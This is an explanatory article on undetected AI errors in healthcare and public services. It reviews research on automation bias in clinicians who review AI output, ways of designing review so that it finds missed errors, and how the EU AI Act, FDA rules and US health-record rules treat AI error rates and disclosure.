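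Even faithful reasoning does not show that an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between faithfulness and correctness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers to 150 medical exam questions often had less faithful explanations than wrong answers did.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It scored ten models on hospital cases and found a strong correlation (0.85) between the quality of their written reasoning and the quality of their diagnoses. But reasoning scored well if it matched an expert panel's, so the score measured whether the reasoning was medically sound, not whether it had produced the diagnosis. Doctors could still treat unsound reasoning as a warning sign if they knew enough to recognise it.

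### Finding the cause of one wrong answer

The most direct way to investigate a single error is to change something and run the model again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which Afolabi and colleagues removed steps from a model's medical reasoning one at a time. They counted a step as a cause only if the model's answer changed without it. Results may differ between tasks, since *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a task's difficulty affects how much the written steps matter.

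Doctors can also test a model's recommendation by changing the information in the question. If the model recommends a drug, they can delete a colleague's opinion from the notes and see whether the recommendation changes. This can reveal that the model was relying on the colleague's opinion, but a recommendation that stays the same can still be wrong.

Interpretability research looks for causes in a network's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of models' behaviour experimentally and found no improvement from interpretability tools, including in a test on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning switched on. Better tools may change this, but on present evidence a hospital should not expect interpretability tools to show why a language model was wrong about a particular patient.

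### What developers publish

Documentation is useful earlier, when a hospital is deciding whether to use a system. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards around the model.

A good card for the scan program would give separate miss rates for small tumours and for each type of scanner. It would also give the length of the developer's follow-up of patients the program cleared, because a short follow-up would leave out tumours that doctors found later.

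The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, assessed 13 companies. Their average score was 40, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

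The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 partly reflects changes to the Index. The 2025 edition added questions about training data, usage and monitoring, and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The new companies alone are unlikely to explain the fall, because even if four of them had scored only 14 each, the other nine companies would have averaged about 52, which is still below 58.

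Exame reports that companies now disclose less about how people use their models and what effects the models have after release, which is where silent failures would appear. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) adds that companies often leave out their systems' limitations. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. Publishing a model does not guarantee good documentation, since DeepSeek and Meta release open models but scored poorly on transparency.

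Business customers may get more information than the public. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell to businesses scored about five times as high as the others on disclosing how they build their models. A hospital may therefore have some power to demand documentation before it buys.

The scores in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* soon go out of date. They cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced. The Index also measures disclosure rather than quality, so a company could score well by publishing poor results in full, though those results would still help a hospital decide where not to use the model.

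Outsiders also collect reports of failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security. A hospital can use such reports to learn what might go wrong, but not to estimate a failure rate. The hospital would need the developer to disclose how many outputs it checked, how it checked them and how many were wrong to estimate that rate.

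## Can human supervisors catch failures that nothing signals?

A hospital that can't get these figures from the developer might ask a radiologist to reread every scan the program clears. If the program misses one tumour in 1,000 cleared scans and the radiologist rereads 50 a day, a missed tumour will come up about once every 20 working days, labelled "clear" like the other 999 scans. Hospitals and public agencies often rely on this kind of review to make AI safe, so it matters how many errors reviewers find.

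### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, or errors of omission, in which they miss something because the automation did not flag it. A radiologist might order a biopsy because the program marked a harmless shadow, or miss a tumour on a scan it labelled "clear".

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace both forms to attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever the automation handles. Usually nothing bad happens, so they learn to check even less. They may also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Experts are affected as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent the problem. Silent failures make it worse, because a reviewer who misses an error doesn't find out and so has no reason to check more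 carefully.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared two kinds of failure in a simulated control task. Participants first used a diagnostic aid that was always right. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. People whose aid had disappeared at least knew they had to work the problem out themselves.

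Supervisors may find the scan program's "clear" label especially hard to disagree with. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### Why rare errors get past people

Even conscientious reviewers become less effective the longer they monitor a system. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies show that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours and that they get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals during a task. People who work with extremely reliable systems also tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

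People are more likely to miss something rare, even when they aren't tired. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that using AI to sort scans by risk could change how radiologists judge them, because some reading lists would then contain more cancers than usual. Tumours would be rarer among the scans the AI clears, because it has already picked out most of them, and those that remain are probably easier to miss.

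Reviewers are also often on a tight schedule with many cases to get through, according to Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan (Hindi, 2025). *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once, and their shift is about to end. Busy hospitals often meet all of these conditions.

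### When a better system gets a worse review

People check reliable systems less carefully, so weaker review can cancel part of an improvement in the AI. Suppose a supplier replaces a program that is wrong in 5% of cases with one that is wrong in 1%. The reviewer used to catch 80% of the errors but, now that errors are rare, catches only 30%. The share of cases with an uncaught error then falls only from 1% to 0.7%.

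| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 400 | 30 |
| Errors that pass | 100 (1.0%) | 70 (0.7%) |
| Cases reviewed per error caught | 25 | 333 |

The new program makes 80% fewer errors, but only 30% fewer get past the reviewer. If its error rate had fallen to 2% instead of 1%, 140 errors would have got past, more than with the old program. At three minutes a case, the reviewer used to catch one error every 75 minutes and now catches one every 17 hours or nearly so.

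The catch rates in this example are invented, and most institutions don't know their own. Experiments can give some idea of these rates, because the researchers plant the errors and so know how many there are.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms they graded correctly:

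| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, found no effect of false AI findings on very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated the same images as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only seven of 30 with it. The study had only nine readers, so it can't establish that experts are immune.

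Language models give reasons for their advice, and doctors can choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

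The doctors who received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 29 points.

Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap may reflect the benefit of right advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem in a randomised study of 457 clinicians by also measuring how well clinicians did without AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that systematically biased AI reduced these clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

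A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system suggested diagnoses while doctors interviewed simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions made the same mistake in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who could not see them. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers can't catch a mistake they would have made on their own, however carefully they check.

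Reviewers who spot a problem may also fail to act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors reading breast images received wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly from nursing, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones. The same study cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI, so the size of the effect depends on the people and the task.

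### Learning from what happens next

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether reviewers correct their view of a system once they see how its patients fare. They recruited 105 doctors online and showed each one 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

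The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer for both was 50. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the wrong label produced outcomes that seemed to confirm it. To detect the error, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the doctors did not notice that either.

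Real doctors have more information about their patients than a label, which should help them. But they rarely get such quick and complete feedback, and the radiologist in the scan example gets almost none.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Reviewers may miss many errors, and adding a person to an AI system may sometimes make its results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

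In the study of fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, the AI's help made people much more accurate, but the combination still counts as a loss because the AI did better alone. Such losses are therefore not evidence that AI makes people worse. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations were most likely to succeed when people were better than the AI to begin with, or when the task was to create content.

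Reviewers can make things worse by rejecting right answers. The new program in the invented example makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and the reviewer catches 30. If the reviewer also overturns 0.5% of the 9,900 right answers, that adds about 50 new errors. The total is then about 120, compared with 100 with no review. With the old program, the same habit would have added far fewer errors than the 400 the reviewer was catching.

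*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises medical trials newer than the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, which ended in mid-2023. In one trial, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors without one on several diagnostic outcomes, though many of the underlying studies are at risk of bias. So AI often helps doctors, but there is much less evidence that doctors improve on a strong AI system by checking it. Even a reviewer who doesn't raise average accuracy could be worth having if they catch a few disastrous errors and add only minor ones.

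### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer has to be able to do the task without AI, and people may lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

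The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggests that the extra workload could explain the fall. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed about the same.

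Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for an average of almost 28 years, and three months seems a short time to forget how to find a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

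| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but after adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse once it was removed than before it was introduced. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI systems and counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI completely, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it, which may make it harder to stay attentive. On this evidence, lasting loss of skill from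 a few months of AI use is possible but unproven. Neither study covers doctors who trained with AI from the start.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. It argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who signs off each decision.

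Suppose a benefits office wants to use a program that wrongly rejects 5% of claims. The office would have to defend that figure if the program decided alone, but if a caseworker reviews its output, the office can say that a person makes every final decision. It can say this even if the caseworker has two minutes per claim and rarely disagrees with the program. When a wrongly rejected claimant complains, the office can also blame the caseworker. A rule requiring human review would then have made it easier to adopt the program and harder to hold anyone responsible for it.

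One objection is that review fails when institutions design it badly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work arguing that, besides being present, a doctor needs the knowledge to judge the output, the time and attention to think about it, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene. The caseworker in the example lacks at least the time.

Some evidence suggests that better design helps supervisors catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured light based on ratings of the advice by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (95%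 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the lights were themselves signals, the trial suggests that doctors make good use of warnings but does not show that they can catch errors without them.

Green has the stronger argument about silent failures. Reviewers need time and authority, but neither makes a wrong answer look different from a right one. The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, since Green does not want to abolish human review. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both for public approval. Anyone who believes well-designed review works should be willing to measure how many errors it catches.

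### Designing a review that can find errors

Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure with 46 skin doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

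Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not fully protect doctors from its errors. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, doctors kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how much the order helped. Answering first also lets a hospital that stores both answers see how often its doctors disagree with the AI and which way they then move. The main drawback is the time it takes, because the doctor has to do the whole task before getting any help.

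Another option is to plant errors. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. A hospital could do the same by adding scans with known tumours to those the program has cleared. Suppose it adds 100 such scans to 10,000 real cases, and the reviewer catches 30 of the planted scans. The catch rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40%. If the reviewer also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 100, and about 70 got through.

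This gives the hospital an estimate of *d*, the share of failures people notice, which a clean record can't provide. Planted cases also make errors more common, which may keep the reviewer more alert. In the example, they raise the rate from one in 100 to about two in 100. But if planted cases are easier to spot than real misses, the estimate will be too high. Someone also has to make sure that no planted result ends up in a patient's file.

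A second reader can help if the two work separately. If each catches 30% of the 100 errors independently, 49 get through instead of 70. The gain shrinks if both miss the same faint tumours, or if the second reader can see that the first has approved the scan. Breast screening programmes in several countries already use two radiologists, and AI can take the place of one. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) found that one radiologist and an AI system detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250. The AI read the mammograms separately, and scans that either reader flagged went to further discussion. This is good evidence for using AI alongside a radiologist who reads every scan, but not for asking a radiologist to approve labels that the AI has already assigned.

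Finally, the hospital can audit cases that nobody flagged. It could give 500 random cases to a radiologist with enough time to read them properly, instead of asking a tired reviewer to glance at all 10,000. The radiologist should not see the program's labels, and the pile should include some known tumours so that the radiologist can't assume every scan is clear. An audit of this size protects few patients directly, because it would include only three or four errors if 70 had passed. But it could reveal that the error rate is far higher than the supplier claimed, and it takes a twentieth as many readings as checking every case. Even a careful auditor will miss a tumour that isn't visible on the scan, so the hospital will have to find out later which of the cleared patients became ill.

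## What does the law require before a high-risk system is used?

A hospital can plant known tumours among cleared scans or audit a random sample, but it might never do either unless a law or contract requires it. The most detailed legal requirements are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act places most duties on the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and fewer on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them.

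### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route is for regulated products. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. That law must also require a third-party assessment of the product. The hospital's scan program would normally fall under this route because it is medical software that affects diagnosis.

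The second route depends on what people use the system for. Annex III lists the sensitive areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. A program that decides who receives a public benefit is on the list. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to drop the registration duty, but legislators kept it.

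A system can count as a safety component because its failure could be dangerous, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of a program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The program qualifies because its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and having it does not take them out of the high-risk category. This partly addresses Green's worry that agencies use human reviewers to legitimise faulty programs. The draft also treats several AI agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless on their own.

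Cars and aircraft can be high-risk under Article 6, but Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to them directly. The EU intends to write similar requirements into the separate laws for those sectors. The European Parliament wanted to treat all the product laws in Annex I this way, including the medical devices law. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, objected that this would largely exempt those sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. In the end, only machinery joined cars and aircraft under this approach, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

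### What Articles 9 to 15 ask for

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the requirements as amended. These are the ones that matter most for unsignalled failures:

| Article | What the provider must do | What it could mean for the scan program |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks and test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | A limit on missed tumours |
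| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for gaps | Enough small tumours in the test set |
| 12, logging | Make the system record events automatically | A record of which version labelled which scan |
| 13, information | Tell deployers what accuracy to expect and what could reduce it | A warning about an untested type of scanner |
| 14, oversight | Enable people to notice anomalies and override the system | A way to reject a "clear" label |
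| 15, accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate accuracy, declare it, and build in resilience to faults | No "clear" label for a file that failed to load |

Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge it.

A log records only what the software writes to it, so if a loading error became a tumour probability of zero, the log might show an ordinary "clear" result. An investigator could still use the log after someone had found the tumour, if the log had been kept. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and longer where the system's purpose calls for it. Missed tumours can take years to appear, so a hospital would need to insist on the longer period.

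Logs can also miss mistakes in how people use a system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. For example, a log may show that a radiologist approved a label at 10:42 but not whether the radiologist looked at the scan.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A supplier would have to tell the hospital if it knows that its program misses 40% of small tumours, but it has no such figure to disclose if it never tested small tumours separately. An inspector could still argue that the problem was foreseeable. The instructions need to give results for particular groups of patients only "when appropriate".

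The European Commission's *Article 14* is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest aim, given the evidence that neither instructions nor practice reliably prevents the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how long a radiologist has for each scan.

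Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is the only high-risk use for which the Act requires a set number of reviewers. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can lift this rule for police, border and asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as measures a provider may use, but does not require them. Having a scan program send unreadable files to a radiologist would be a good way to comply, though the provider could choose another.

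### No fixed threshold and no rate for warnings

None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or requires a provider to measure what share of its errors a system flags. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses both the metrics and the thresholds, but they must suit the system's purpose.

That condition allows a wide range of limits. Suppose the supplier of the scan program sets a limit of one missed tumour in 100 cleared scans, and tests the program on 300 cleared scans without finding a miss. By the rule of three, that test is just large enough to support the supplier's limit, whereas the hospital's own limit of one in 2,500 would require 7,500 cleared scans without a miss. A regulator might reject the supplier's limit as inappropriate, but would have to argue this without a figure from the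 Act.

If the suppliers of the invented X-ray systems A and B declared accuracy but not the share of errors their systems flag, B would look better, although it flags none of its errors. B's supplier might have to mention the lack of flags as a limitation. But A's supplier could advertise that its program "flags doubtful cases" without having measured how many errors the flags catch.

The Act covers both exam scoring and surgical robots, and no single error rate would make sense for both. But legislators could have required providers to measure and declare the share of errors flagged without setting a required level, as they already do for accuracy. The Commission must also encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, which could include a measure of warnings.

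### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the technical standards are unfinished.

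The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for regulated products whose own safety laws give equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. Until it does, the maker of a scan program cannot be sure which parts of the Act will apply in full.

A hospital that turned a general language model into a triage tool would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under one change to the law, the model's supplier must tell the hospital about the model's "known limitations and failure modes", and can be fined if it does not. This could spread information that otherwise stays inside one company. However, the duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a supplier can't pass on failures it hasn't discovered.

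### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" are too vague to test, so the EU relies on harmonised standards to fill in the details. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, reviews the results and publishes references to those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. If a system meets one of these standards, authorities presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies may show compliance in other ways, but without the benefit of this presumption.

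The standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. That standard describes how a company should organise its work, so a company could follow it even if nobody has agreed how to measure missed tumours.

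The draft standard most relevant to silent failure is prEN 18229, which is planned in two parts. The first part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covers accuracy and robustness. The second part is the obvious place for a common method of measuring whether a system's warnings identify its errors. If that part contains only accuracy metrics, system B could meet it more easily than system A.

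This gives private standards bodies considerable influence over what the law means in practice. A non-governmental organisation complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent.

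The presumption of conformity has a stronger basis than the presumption that protected Horizon, because a company must first apply a standard that the Commission has reviewed. But if the standard does not cover unflagged errors, meeting it provides no evidence about them.

### Who does the assessment

For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own compliance. Only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The provider of a program that rejects benefit claims would therefore choose its own thresholds, run its own tests and decide whether the results were good enough. Authorities can inspect the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to see them before the program is used.

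Regulated products go through the assessment required by the safety law that covers them, which then also includes the AI requirements. For the scan program, this would normally involve a notified body for medical devices. These bodies may also assess compliance with the AI requirements if the authorities have checked that they are competent to do so. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

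Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer can do this only when standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, also cover all the AI requirements. The missing standards therefore affect who assesses the product as well as what they check.

### Was the delay justified?

The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards were not ready, and many countries had not set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs. Under the old dates, companies would have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same vague wording differently. A hospital comparing two scan programs would also have learned little from declared accuracy figures that each supplier had calculated in its own way.

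The case against the delay is that some duties could have started without standards. A supplier that has measured its miss rate can already declare it, along with the number of scans it tested and how long it followed up the patients. A hospital would have found even figures that were hard to compare more useful than none.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. Systems already on the market when the duties begin need not comply unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later copy of the same model, so a supplier that sells one copy before August 2028 can keep selling that model unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

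This arrangement discourages suppliers from looking for silent faults in old models, because redesigning a model to fix one may mean meeting all the new requirements, while an unchanged model can stay on sale. EU medical device law limits the problem for the scan program, because it already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence and correct dangerous defects. No comparable product safety law protects someone wrongly refused a benefit by a program, and the delay to the Annex III rules is the longer of the two.

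On balance, the EU had good reason to postpone outside assessments, because few bodies were ready to carry them out, but much less reason to postpone the duty to tell deployers what the provider already knows about a system's errors.

### Other ways to regulate errors before use

Regulators in the United States and in European aviation ask for different evidence about errors:

| Rules | Evidence about errors before use | Limit on errors | Warnings |
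|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Declared accuracy and known limitations | Provider chooses | No required rate |
| FDA device rules | Test results, often compared with an older device | Depends on the device | No general required rate |
| US rule on decision software in health records | Description of the model and its test results | None | None required |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Performance under defined operating conditions | Depends on how severe a failure would be | System should warn when it leaves those conditions |
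| NIST framework (voluntary) | Demonstrated validity, reliability and safety | Organisation chooses | Encourages systems that fail safely |

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need direct evidence that they are safe and effective. The manufacturer has to convince someone outside the company before selling the device, unlike most Annex III providers in the EU. But a new device can share the hidden weaknesses of the older one it is compared with. If nobody noticed how many tumours the older program missed, a new program could match its apparent performance and miss just as many.

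For some devices, the FDA reduces the harm of silent failure by restricting what the software may do. Under one federal regulation, programs that alert doctors to urgent scans may not remove any scan from the reading queue, so a radiologist still reads the scans they fail to flag, though with some delay. The invented hospital's program would not fit this category because it sends patients home without a human reading their scans.

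The FDA can also approve changes to a device in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and what the risks are. An update that passes the planned tests needs no new application. For example, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the scan program for a new scanner and release the update only if it finds at least 95% of the tumours in a set of 1,000 known cases.

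Such a plan contains the kind of numerical threshold that the AI Act leaves to the provider, and the regulator sees the plan before the change happens. The plan works only for problems that the test cases can reveal, so an update that was worse at finding small tumours could still pass a test on large ones. The AI Act's weaker counterpart requires the instructions for use to describe any changes the provider planned at the first assessment.

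Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises doctors from the medical device rules if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers can now supply more programs to doctors without showing the FDA how often those programs are wrong. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the reasons for bad advice will catch it, but experiments on doctors given wrong advice offer little support for this.

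Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required some transparency from developers who want the government to certify their electronic health record software. A developer that supplies a predictive model with the software must give users access to 31 pieces of information, including the model's purpose, uses to avoid, and measures of its performance. The rule sets no minimum performance, and a developer can state that results from external tests are not available. Even that statement would help a hospital considering a sepsis model, because the hospital would know to run its own test.

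In December 2025 the US health department proposed to remove these transparency requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of certification. The people who choose software for a hospital can use the required model details before anyone relies on the software, though long lists of them take developers time to compile and busy doctors may never open them. Without the requirements, a developer could sell a hospital a program that falls outside the FDA's device rules and have no specific federal duty to disclose its error rate.

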